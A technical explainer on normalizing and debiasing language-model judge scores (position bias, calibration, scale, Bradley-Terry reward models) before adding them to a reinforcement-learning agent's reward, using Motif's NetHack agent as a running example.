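# Normalizing noisy language-model scores before adding them to an agent's reward

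## Language-model scores as one term of an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (a robot's camera image, the screen of a game) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

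$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Many algorithms decide which actions to make more likely by computing an advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the estimated average. *MIRL* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images, computes the advantage in a common way. It samples a group of responses to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

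Writing an agent's reward is often difficult. A reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise is easy to state, but an agent that never reaches the solution can't learn from it, as Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. One remedy is to have a language model evaluate the agent. In an early example, *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description or a few examples of the desired behaviour and turned its evaluations of the agent into the reward. A language model can also score the agent alongside a reward that the environment already provides, and the designer then has to add the two together.

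### The composite reward

The usual way to add them is a weighted sum:

$$R_t = r^{\text{env}}_t + \lambda \, r^{\text{adv}}_t$$

Here $r^{\text{env}}$ is the environment's reward, $r^{\text{adv}}$ is the advisor's score, and $\lambda$ is the nominal coefficient, the number a researcher writes in front of the advisor's term. Zheng and colleagues use exactly this form. The effective weight, by contrast, is how much the advisor's term changes which behaviour the agent prefers.

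*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate a computer or play text games. A whole attempt earns +1 for success or −1 for failure. A language model also judges each step three times, answering +1 or −1 each time, and the step's reward is the outcome plus $\lambda$ times the mean verdict, with $\lambda = 1$ by default. At this setting, a step with three negative verdicts in a successful attempt earns 1 − 1 = 0, and a step with three positive verdicts in a failed attempt also earns 0. With any larger $\lambda$, unanimous verdicts that disagree with the outcome would outweigh it. The two terms can be compared directly from the formula only because both run from −1 to +1, and most language-model scores are not on a scale that matches the outcome's.

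### The forms of an advisor's answer

The most obvious way to get a score from a language model is to ask for a number, or a word that stands for one. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask Google's Gemini to rate short stretches of an agent's behaviour, one at a time, on an ordered scale such as "very bad" to "very good". Early in training nearly everything is rated "bad", and a network that learns from such lopsided data tends to predict "bad" for everything, so they rebalanced the training batches.

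Language models are also not good at writing precise numbers. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) avoids asking for one. It shows a model a video of a robot, states that the robot completes the task, and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as its next output. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true order of the video frames, against 0.32 for an older method that asks the model to write progress values. The older method also shuffles the frames first, so the answer format probably does not account for the whole gap. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a different collection of robot videos, the written numbers did better (0.57 against 0.43), which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the chat formatting that Gemini's interface imposes.

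A plain yes or no is coarser. Zheng and colleagues ask a language model whether a game message is "helpful" or "unhelpful", so, as they acknowledge, finding a few gold pieces earns the same reward as finding hundreds. Using the probability of "yes" allows some gradation. It can also correct a bias. *VLAW* (2026), another robotics project, found its model's direct yes/no answers too optimistic and counted an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" was high. Chen and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as their reward, which has a maximum of zero and no lower bound.

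In a comparison, the advisor sees two outcomes and picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known comparison prompt for judging chatbots, which allows the answers A, B or a tie and tells the model to avoid position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt. Luu and colleagues object that a single comparison carries little information, that two trajectories roughly double the text or images the model must process, and that the model often invents a difference between two equally bad attempts. Zheng and colleagues tried comparisons and yes/no labels on the same game and found no significant gain from comparisons. They suspect this is because their tasks take place in the earliest part of the game, where an agent meets only a small fraction of the possible messages.

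The last form involves no answer in words. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, converts both pictures and text into vectors (embeddings) in a shared space, and Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, take the cosine of the angle between two of them as the reward:

$$r^{\text{adv}}(s) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_{\text{text}} \cdot \mathbf{e}_{\text{image}}(s)}{\|\mathbf{e}_{\text{text}}\| \, \|\mathbf{e}_{\text{image}}(s)\|}$$

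The text might be "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the image the current view of a simulated robot. With this score as the only reward, the robot learned five of eight poses perfectly, including kneeling, but never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. The main advantage of such a score is speed. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) adds one to a hand-written reward and needs about 5 milliseconds per video frame, while captioning the frame with a language model takes about 2 seconds.

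One form can also be converted into another. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) converts cosine similarities into the probability that the agent has reached one goal out of a set of possible goals, then converts that probability into a yes or no.

### From answers to a reward model

Large language models are too slow to label everything an agent does. Zheng and colleagues ran their agents at around 30,000 game steps per second for two billion steps. In that time, a server running Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, labelled about 810,000 messages, roughly 0.04% of what the agent observed. Researchers therefore commonly collect a limited number of labels and train a much smaller network, the reward model, to reproduce them.

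A reward model also scores messages the advisor never labeled. Zheng and colleagues compared one with a lookup table, which stores the advisor's labels and gives zero to any message not in the table. When they discarded 99% of the labels, the agent using the lookup table did much worse, but the agent using the reward model did about as well as before.

Ratings and yes/no labels give the reward model a target to aim at. Comparisons do not, since no outcome comes with a score attached. The missing link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that each item $A$ has a hidden score $r_A$ and that the probability of $A$ beating $B$ is

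$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are 3 and 2, $A$ wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network's scores until these probabilities fit the advisor's recorded verdicts as closely as possible.

The right-hand side depends only on the difference $r_A - r_B$. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73% because the factor $e^{100}$ cancels, so we can't distinguish the two pairs of scores, however many comparisons we collect. Statisticians therefore set the overall level of the scores by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero because this minimizes the total variance of the estimates. A reward model's raw output of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and an output of 0 does not mean "neutral".

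The gaps measure how consistently the advisor prefers $A$, which need not match how much better $A$ is. A gap of 1 corresponds to the advisor preferring $A$ 73% of the time, and a gap of 4.6 to 99% of the time. A trivial improvement that the advisor spots every time therefore gets an enormous gap. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which an item that wins and never loses has no finite best-fitting score. A real network still gives such an item a finite score, if only because training stops. So the spread of a reward model's scores depends on the advisor's consistency and on details of the training run, neither of which is related to the units of the environment's reward.

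### Why the scale of one term matters

If the advisor's score were the whole reward, its scale would hardly matter. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the expected return of every policy by ten, and whichever policy came first still comes first. (Training may become faster or less stable, since the size of the learning updates can depend on the size of the rewards. The recipe in *MIRL* removes even that effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor.)

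In a sum this no longer holds. Take a made-up dungeon game with two possible behaviours and $\lambda = 1$:

| Behaviour | Return from environment | Return from advisor | Sum | Both terms × 10 | Advisor's term × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush downstairs | 5 | 1 | **6** | **60** | 15 |
| Explore each level | 2 | 3 | 5 | 50 | **32** |

Rushing has the higher total reward, and it still does when both terms are multiplied by ten. If only the advisor's term is multiplied by ten, exploring has the higher total by a wide margin. In this example, multiplying the advisor's term by anything above 1.5 is enough to change which behaviour is best.

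Multiplying the advisor's scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten. One therefore cannot judge the advisor's influence from a coefficient of 0.1 without knowing how widely its scores vary between the behaviours the agent could choose. If a retrained reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, the advisor's influence doubles while the coefficient stays the same. Normalization is meant to keep that spread constant.

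EPIC distance, a standard measure for comparing reward functions, cannot detect this problem because it is designed to ignore differences that leave the best policy unchanged. It treats a score and ten times that score as identical. Rocamonde and colleagues use it to compare their CLIP reward with the true reward, which is appropriate because their reward is used alone. It is not appropriate for a term in a sum, where the score's scale affects how much it counts relative to the other terms.

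Potential-based shaping adds a language model's score to the reward in a way that can leave the best policy unchanged. The score acts as a potential $\Phi(s)$ attached to each state, and the agent receives the environment's reward plus the discounted change in potential, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, only the starting state's potential remains, and no action can change it, so the best policy is the same whatever the scale of $\Phi$. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) adds a term of this kind for an agent that pursues subgoals proposed by a language model, and the cancellation is exact while the subgoal stays fixed. Such a term can speed up learning, but it cannot make the agent prefer anything new, as a plain weighted sum of score and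 reward can, for better or worse.

### Motif

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a plain weighted sum and documents unusually well how it transforms the language-model scores. It trains agents to play NetHack, an old and very difficult computer game in which the player explores a newly generated dungeon each time. The game prints a short message, such as "You find a hidden door", on 10% to 20% of its screens, and the language model is given only these messages.

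The method has three stages. In the first, Klissarov and colleagues collected about ten million observations from games played by an existing NetHack agent at various points in its training, and drew 500,000 pairs from them. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 then compared the two messages in each pair. The prompt instructed it to recall relevant knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages, and answer with the first, the second or "none". In one pair, one message mentioned a staircase and an orcish helm, and the other was "It's solid stone". The model chose the staircase message, and its stated reason was that stairs offer a way to make progress. A script searched each output for the answer, prompted the model once more if it found none, and dropped the pair if the second output had no answer either. Pairs of identical messages, between 5% and 10% of the total, were automatically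 labelled "none".

The second stage trains a reward model on these verdicts. The model is a small network that reads the message character by character and outputs a score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which in its standard form does not allow ties, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes. Klissarov and colleagues therefore count a "none" as half a win for each side, which pulls the two scores together.

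In the third stage, a fresh agent plays the game and learns from the reward model's scores. Klissarov and colleagues first standardize these scores, then set the low ones to zero and shrink the reward for messages that recur within an episode. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the result and the game's own reward. The game's reward is the game score in one task, and in others it is 50 for reaching a certain dungeon level or finding a character called the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues also ran agents with the weight of the game's reward set to zero. Rescaling the reward model's term could not have changed the best policy for those agents, but it could have for agents that received both rewards.

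## How the scores go wrong: prompt order, calibration and repeated queries

When a language model scores behaviour whose true quality is $q$, we can write the score $s$ as a sum of three parts:

$$s = g(q) + b(c) + \varepsilon$$

The function $g$ distorts quality, for example by making every score too low or by giving good and very good behaviour nearly the same score. The bias $b(c)$ depends on circumstances $c$ unrelated to quality, such as which option comes first in the prompt, and is the same whenever $c$ is the same. The noise $\varepsilon$ changes with every query and averages to zero.

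Most measurements of these parts come from research on "LLM judges", language models that grade essays or chatbot answers. A judge does the same job as an advisor, except that no agent learns from its grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint by an independent researcher, had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian school essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and then split the variance of the grades by source:

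| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between their topics | 60% |
| Some models are harsher than others | 17% |
| Particular models favour or mark down particular essays | 14% |
| The same model grades the same essay differently on a repeat | 8% |

The last 1% comes from models grading some topics more harshly than others. A designer who uses a single advisor can treat its harshness as a constant. The 14% and the 8% are worse because they change which essay ranks higher, and repeating the query reduces only the 8%. The 60% reflects what the twelve models agree on, which is not the same as true quality. Each model's grades correlated at only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks, which contain errors of their own.

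### Harsh, compressed and bunched scores

On average, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded 30 points above the human marks and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. Sunkavalli also used English essays marked by two trained people. The two markers' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the grades on the Brazilian essays by 133 points, so an advisor's zero point can move mid-project if its provider replaces the model.

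The models also seemed to compress the scale. They graded the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this is an artefact, because an essay with a top human mark probably benefited from some luck in the marking, so a second mark would tend to be lower. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by sorting them by one person's marks and comparing the models' marks with the other person's. The compression remained on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on one. It is therefore unsafe to assume either that an advisor compresses its scores or that it doesn't.

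Ratings also bunch on a few numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to questions in maths, science, coding and general chat. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave a 5 in 78.9% of cases, though some of those fives were deserved because many of the answers were correct. Kim and colleagues then changed only the range of permitted numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the most common grade was 7.0, apparently because 7 is a round number. A 7.0 on that scale becomes 80 when rescaled to 0–100, while a 5 out of 5 becomes 100. Over 80% of the grades rescaled from the 6.2–7.2 range differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–100 scale.

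Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer nearly solved the problem for maths questions. The share of grades more than 10 points away from the 0–5 result fell from 65% to 3%. For open-ended chat questions, it fell only from 97% to 72%. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the range. When Kim and colleagues switched from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 13% of GPT-5.4's grades moved by more than 10 points, against 99% for Llama 3.1 8B. Zheng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to label game messages, but they asked it for a yes or no, which avoids number ranges.

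Bunching loses information. If 79 out of 100 answers get a 5, the scores don't distinguish the best of those 79 from the worst, and no later transformation of the scores can recover the difference.

### Position bias

An early test of position bias is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It asked models to compare two similar answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions, then again with the answers swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

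Newer models do better on average, but they vary a lot. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models in March and April 2026, showing them each pair in both orders. Without position bias, each position should win half the time. The deviation from one half was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, whose favoured position won 69% of the time. Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning modes of models that have them, so the figures may not hold for those models in normal use.

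Among the 16 models with counts of changed verdicts, the median model changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4 changed 35% of its verdicts in a 2023 test, but that test deliberately used similar answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because nearly all the pairs an agent produces early in training are close in quality.

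The same model can favour different positions in different tests. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of news articles. Its verdict depended on the order in 329 pairs, and in 273 of these it picked the second place both times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used chatbot-style questions, the same model gave most of its votes to the answer in first place on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more lopsided on the summaries (second place in 794 pairs, first place in one), yet its deviation was a modest 0.041 in the test by Norman and colleagues. A designer therefore has to measure position bias with the actual prompt on the actual kind of behaviour, rather than rely on published figures.

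Bias from prompt order is also easy to miss. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) say they withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, their benchmark for LLM judges, partly because the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" would have got a perfect score.

Even when a model rates a single item, the order in which the prompt lists the possible ratings can affect the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* by listing the options of five-point scales in ten different orders, with each rating appearing exactly twice in each place. A model without position bias should then pick each place 20% of the time, regardless of the items' quality. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last place 31.4% of the time and the first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.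 When several candidates competed, changing the order of the rating options changed which candidate came top on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### Asking in both orders

The standard way to correct for option order in comparisons is to ask the model twice, swapping the options the second time, and combine the answers. The method of combining them matters more than one might expect.

Suppose the advisor reports a probability that A is better. It's convenient to work with the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is also the gap between two scores in the Bradley-Terry model. Say the true log-odds for A are 0.5, and that coming first adds 1 to an option's log-odds:

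| | Log-odds for A | Probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| A comes first | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B comes first | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Average of the log-odds | **0.5** | **0.62** |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Averaging the log-odds cancels the bonus exactly and gives the correct probability, 0.62. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.60. The difference is small here but grows with the bias. If coming first added 3 instead of 1, the averaged probability would be 0.52, while the averaged log-odds would still give 0.62. The cancellation is exact only if position adds the same amount in both orders, which isn't guaranteed for a real model.

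Many advisors give only a verdict, with no probability. In the example, A wins when it comes first and B wins when B comes first, so the usual practice is to record a tie. Any true gap smaller than the position bonus is recorded as a tie in this way. A true gap of 1.2 would still be detected, because A would win in both orders (by 2.2 and 0.2).

Asking twice also doubles the number of queries, which for a dataset the size of Motif's means another 500,000. An alternative is to ask once per pair and choose the order at random. The position bonus then helps A as often as B, so over many pairs it behaves like noise. This noise preserves the ranking of the options but shrinks the gaps between them, and small gaps shrink by a larger fraction than big ones. For a true gap of 0.5, a reward model that matched the resulting verdicts perfectly would learn the averaged probability of 0.60, which corresponds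 to a gap of 0.40. A true gap of 2 would come out as 1.67.

Xu and colleagues average a model's ratings over several orders of the rating scale's options. Random orders worked about as well as their balanced set. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Averaging brought the ratings closer to people's mainly when the model had a strong bias.

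### Letting the advisor answer "neither"

When two options are equally good, a forced choice can only reflect position, wording or chance. Motif avoids this by including a "none" option. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, one message is empty, as often happens in NetHack, and the other is "It's solid stone". Neither has useful information, and Llama 2 picked neither. Forcing a choice would have pushed the two scores apart for no reason.

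Letting the model abstain requires no extra queries, but it depends on the model abstaining when it has no basis for a choice. A model with a strong position bias may confidently pick the first option instead. Swapping the order of the options catches this error because the verdict changes, so the two repairs work well together.

### Repeated and reworded queries

A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable word. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested how temperature affects ratings by having a model rate 30 chatbot answers five times each. The average standard deviation of the five ratings was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Averaging the five ratings worked well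 at every temperature, and the rank correlation between the averages and the true levels stayed at about 0.88. However, the test was easy because the answers came from only three widely separated levels.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between repeated queries but hides some of the model's uncertainty. Sunkavalli found that the temperature of 0.7 used in the main experiment accounted for between 38% and 100% of this variation, depending on the model. If a model gives one verdict a probability of 55% and the other 45%, at temperature 0 it will return the first every time, and the designer can no longer see that the choice was nearly a coin flip. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias but also agreed with itself almost perfectly on repeated queries (0.992), because it made the same mistakes each time.

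Average accuracy can also hide noise, because individual verdicts can change in both directions and leave the average the same. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of agents' tool calls, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B varied by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. The paper treats this as an upper limit on how much the judge varies from run to run, but individual verdicts could have varied more. That variation matters for an agent because each verdict becomes a reward.

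Rewording a grading prompt has a large effect on a model's scores. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each prompt. One version asks whether a response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Five runs of a fixed prompt at a temperature near 0 agreed at 0.89. Across the five wordings, agreement averaged 0.40 in their table of results, though their text gives 0.24. People who worked from the same reworded instructions agreed at 0.80. A fixed prompt at temperature 0.7 gave 0.39, so rewording the prompt lowered agreement about as much as raising the temperature.

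Some of the disagreement between wordings might be the model's ordinary noise. To separate this noise from the effect of wording, Bellibatlu and colleagues ask each question four times, twice in each of two wordings, and measure how much lower agreement is between wordings than between identical prompts. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four of their tasks. The loss was largest when the judge had to rate a summary from 1 to 5, roughly three times the loss on the next worst task. They point out that a very noisy judge can look insensitive to wording because its agreement is already low on identical prompts, so they don't interpret results from judges that give the same answer to identical prompts less than 90% of the time.

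Designers usually keep one prompt wording throughout an agent's training. The wording then affects every query in the same way, so its effect is part of the bias, and repeating the query won't reveal it. Rewording Motif's prompt, for example, changed how its agents played. Asking in several wordings makes the effect vary between answers, so averaging them can reduce it. Subasic and colleagues combined wordings selectively and got 86% of the stability of using all five, with about twice the compute of a single query instead of five times.

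### Calibration

A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it reports 80% confidence that A is better, people should prefer A in 80% of such cases.

For yes/no labels, two error rates describe the problem. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the model approves a correct answer and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If a fraction $\theta$ of the answers is correct, the expected fraction the model approves is

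$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the two rates from human-labelled answers, then solve for $\theta$. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a model approves 42% of the answers when only 20% are correct, and the formula recovers the 20%. In one of their examples, they need about 200 human labels to estimate $\theta$ to within an interval of 10 percentage points.

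The correction fixes an average but doesn't change individual labels. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every message the model approves. A helpful message then receives 0.9 on average and an unhelpful one 0.3, instead of 1 and 0. If the error rates are the same for every kind of message, this is fairly harmless, because helpful messages still receive more reward. But if the model wrongly approves 80% of one kind of useless message, the agent can get an average reward of 0.8 per message by producing more of that kind, and the overall error rates may hardly reflect the problem.

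The same thing happens with stated confidence. Suppose a judge always reports 80% confidence that people will prefer answer A. People actually prefer A 70% of the time when it is the longer answer and 90% of the time when it is the shorter one. If both cases are equally common, the judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but it overrates longer answers by 10 percentage points and underrates shorter ones by 10.

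Multicalibration requires a judge to be calibrated within many such groups at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to comparisons with a method called CaLLM. CaLLM needs the judge's stated confidence from a single query, a numerical representation (an embedding) of how the two answers differ, and a set of comparisons with known human preferences. An algorithm searches the embeddings for groups in which the confidence is systematically too high or too low and adjusts it there. The user doesn't have to name the groups, so in principle the method can also correct biases that nobody has noticed.

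The experiments used Meta's open model Muse Glimmer as the judge on five datasets of human preferences. Compared with the raw confidence, CaLLM reduced the calibration error linked to position by a median of 64%, the error linked to length by 60%, and the error linked to the judge favouring its own model family by 46%. The best alternatives reduced these errors by 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Naming the suspected biases lowered the errors further.

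One alternative was to ask the judge in both orders and average the two confidences. The average doesn't depend on the order, so any remaining calibration error must be ordinary over- or underconfidence, which swapping can't fix. On one of the smaller datasets, where the raw judge already had little position bias, averaging both orders did better than CaLLM on position bias.

CaLLM's drawback for reinforcement learning is that it needs human labels. People often use a language model as an advisor because they have no such labels. After correction, the error linked to position was 2.8% on the largest dataset (about 74,000 comparisons) and 13.4% on the smallest (709), although the datasets also differ in other ways. CaLLM also handles only comparisons between two options, and the paper didn't train an agent with it. An agent keeps reaching new situations as it improves, so a correction fitted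 to its early behaviour may not suit its later behaviour.

### Which remedy fits which error

Most designers will have no human labels and will have to work with the scores alone. What they can repair then depends on the kind of error:

| Error | Example | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift or scale | A new model version grades everything lower | Standardizing | In $s = a + kq$ with $k > 0$, both $a$ and $k$ cancel |
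| Distortion that preserves order | Good and very good behaviour get nearly the same score | Rank normalization | Any increasing $g$ leaves the order unchanged |
| Independent noise | A repeated query gives a different score | Averaging | The average of $n$ queries has $1/n$ of the noise variance |
| Position | The first option wins too often | Both orders, or a random order | The bonus goes to each option equally often |
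| Bias tied to content | Longer messages score higher | None of these | The bias travels with the message |

Sunkavalli's essay data give a rough idea of how much the simplest corrections help when grades have to match a human scale. The typical error of the raw grades was 191 points. Correcting each model's average using 100 human-marked essays reduced it to 160, and correcting the scale as well reduced it to 154. About four fifths of the error remained, partly because the human marks are imperfect and partly because each model's grades differ from them in ways specific to particular essays.

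Motif's language model tended to prefer longer messages, which is an error of the last kind in the table. Suppose a wordy message is worth 1 and a short one is worth 2, but length adds 1.5 to the wordy one's score. The wordy message then scores 2.5 and the short one 2. Standardizing or ranking the scores leaves the wordy message ahead. Repeating the query doesn't help because length adds the same 1.5 every time, and swapping the order doesn't help because the message is just as long in second place.

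Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost disappeared in recent models, with correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict on MT-Bench. This is hard to reconcile with Bellibatlu and colleagues' finding that human voters on MT-Bench chose the longer answer about 70% of the time. Judges that mostly agree with those voters should show some correlation with length too, so the measure may be failing to detect it. The result also comes from chatbot answers and may not hold for one-line game messages.

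To remove a length bias, the designer has to include length in the correction, for example by estimating its effect on the verdicts and predicting the advisor's verdict on two messages of equal length. Even then, the scores alone don't show how much of the effect to remove, because a longer NetHack message may well describe more of what happened, which would justify part of the advisor's preference for it.

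## Centring and scaling the scores

Standardizing combines two operations. Centring subtracts a mean, which sets the score that counts as zero. Scaling divides by a measure of spread, which sets how much a one-point difference is worth next to the environment's reward. Three formulas are common for a score $s$:

$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad m = \frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{s}{\sigma_t}$$

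The first is standardizing, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The second, min-max scaling, sends the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. The third divides by a running standard deviation $\sigma_t$, which the program updates as new scores arrive, and doesn't subtract anything. For the scores 4, 6, 6 and 8, which have a standard deviation of 1.41, they give:

| Raw score | Standardized | Min-max | Divided by the standard deviation |
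|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.41 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 1 | 5.66 |

Only standardizing gives an average of zero. Min-max scaling also depends entirely on the lowest and highest scores. If a fifth score of 48 were added, the original four would all fall between 0 and 0.09. A score that high can't occur with ratings from 1 to 10, but a reward model's output has no upper limit.

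*FLOORA* (2026), a language model for architectural design, combines a reward model's unbounded score with automatic checks of geometry and function that are scored from 0 to 1. Without scaling, the reward model's score grew much larger than the check scores, and the designs did substantially worse on both checks. A scaling setting of 3 gave the best balance, and a setting of 10 made the results on both checks worse.

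### Which scores the statistics come from

Motif uses a fixed dataset and, according to Zheng and colleagues, computes the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores once, over the observations that the language model labelled. A given message therefore has the same standardized score throughout training. Their own system, ONI, has a variant that also learns from comparisons, but its set of labelled messages grows while the agent plays. This variant instead uses a running mean and standard deviation over the agent's experience, so the same message can have a lower standardized score later in training.

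A third possibility is a group of attempts at the same task. This is the recipe that *MIRL* follows, and its usual name is GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) applies it to robots, with some of the scores coming from a vision-language model:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A score of 6 gets a positive advantage if the other attempts scored 3 and a negative one if they scored 8. This helps when an advisor grades every attempt at a hard task harshly, because subtracting the mean removes the shared harshness.

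When an advisor scores every step, the designer also has to choose whether to pool steps or attempts. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) pools the segments of all attempts in a group when it uses GRPO. With REINFORCE++, it pools the whole training batch, which mixes different tasks.

*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) has a language model rate each attempt on three criteria, maps the ratings linearly to a single number between −1 and 1, and then standardizes that number over the batch. Standardizing cancels the map's overall shift and scale, so the map affects only the relative weights of the three criteria.

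### An older comparison of normalizers

In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) compared min-max scaling, division by a running standard deviation, and no normalization. They tested these options on eight exploration bonuses, not on language-model scores. Such bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and are computed from quantities such as a network's prediction error. They trained agents on Super Mario Bros with the bonus as the only reward, and on a grid world with a rare reward for success, repeating each setting ten times.

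Without normalization, agents generally failed to explore. Dividing by a running standard deviation was the default, but in Super Mario Bros., min-max scaling gave better and more consistent results for most of the bonuses.

The bonus was the only reward in Super Mario Bros, so its scale couldn't change the best policy and must have caused the failures there by disrupting learning. Min-max scaling may not have the same advantage with an advisor's ratings, because exploration bonuses fade as the agent gets used to a place, while an advisor's ratings need not fade.

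### How a constant offset rewards long or short episodes

Write each score as a constant plus a deviation, $s_t = c + d_t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the scores add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t = cT + \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t$$

If the scores average 0.7 per step, an agent that lasts 100 steps collects 70 whatever it does. This is harmless if every episode lasts 100 steps, because every policy gets the same 70. But suppose finishing the task gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode with 100 steps left. Without discounting, the agent would give up 70 to gain 50, so it does better by wandering around. Discounting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 100 steps are worth about 44, which is less than the reward for finishing, but an endless stream of scores is worth 70, which is still more.

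A negative average has the opposite effect. At −0.7 per step, an agent that dies after 10 steps loses 7 and one that survives for 100 steps loses 70. Chen and colleagues use the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so an agent that received it at every step would have a reason to end the episode quickly.

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the overall level of its scores is arbitrary. Without centring, details of the training run would therefore determine whether the agent prolongs the episode or ends it early by dying.

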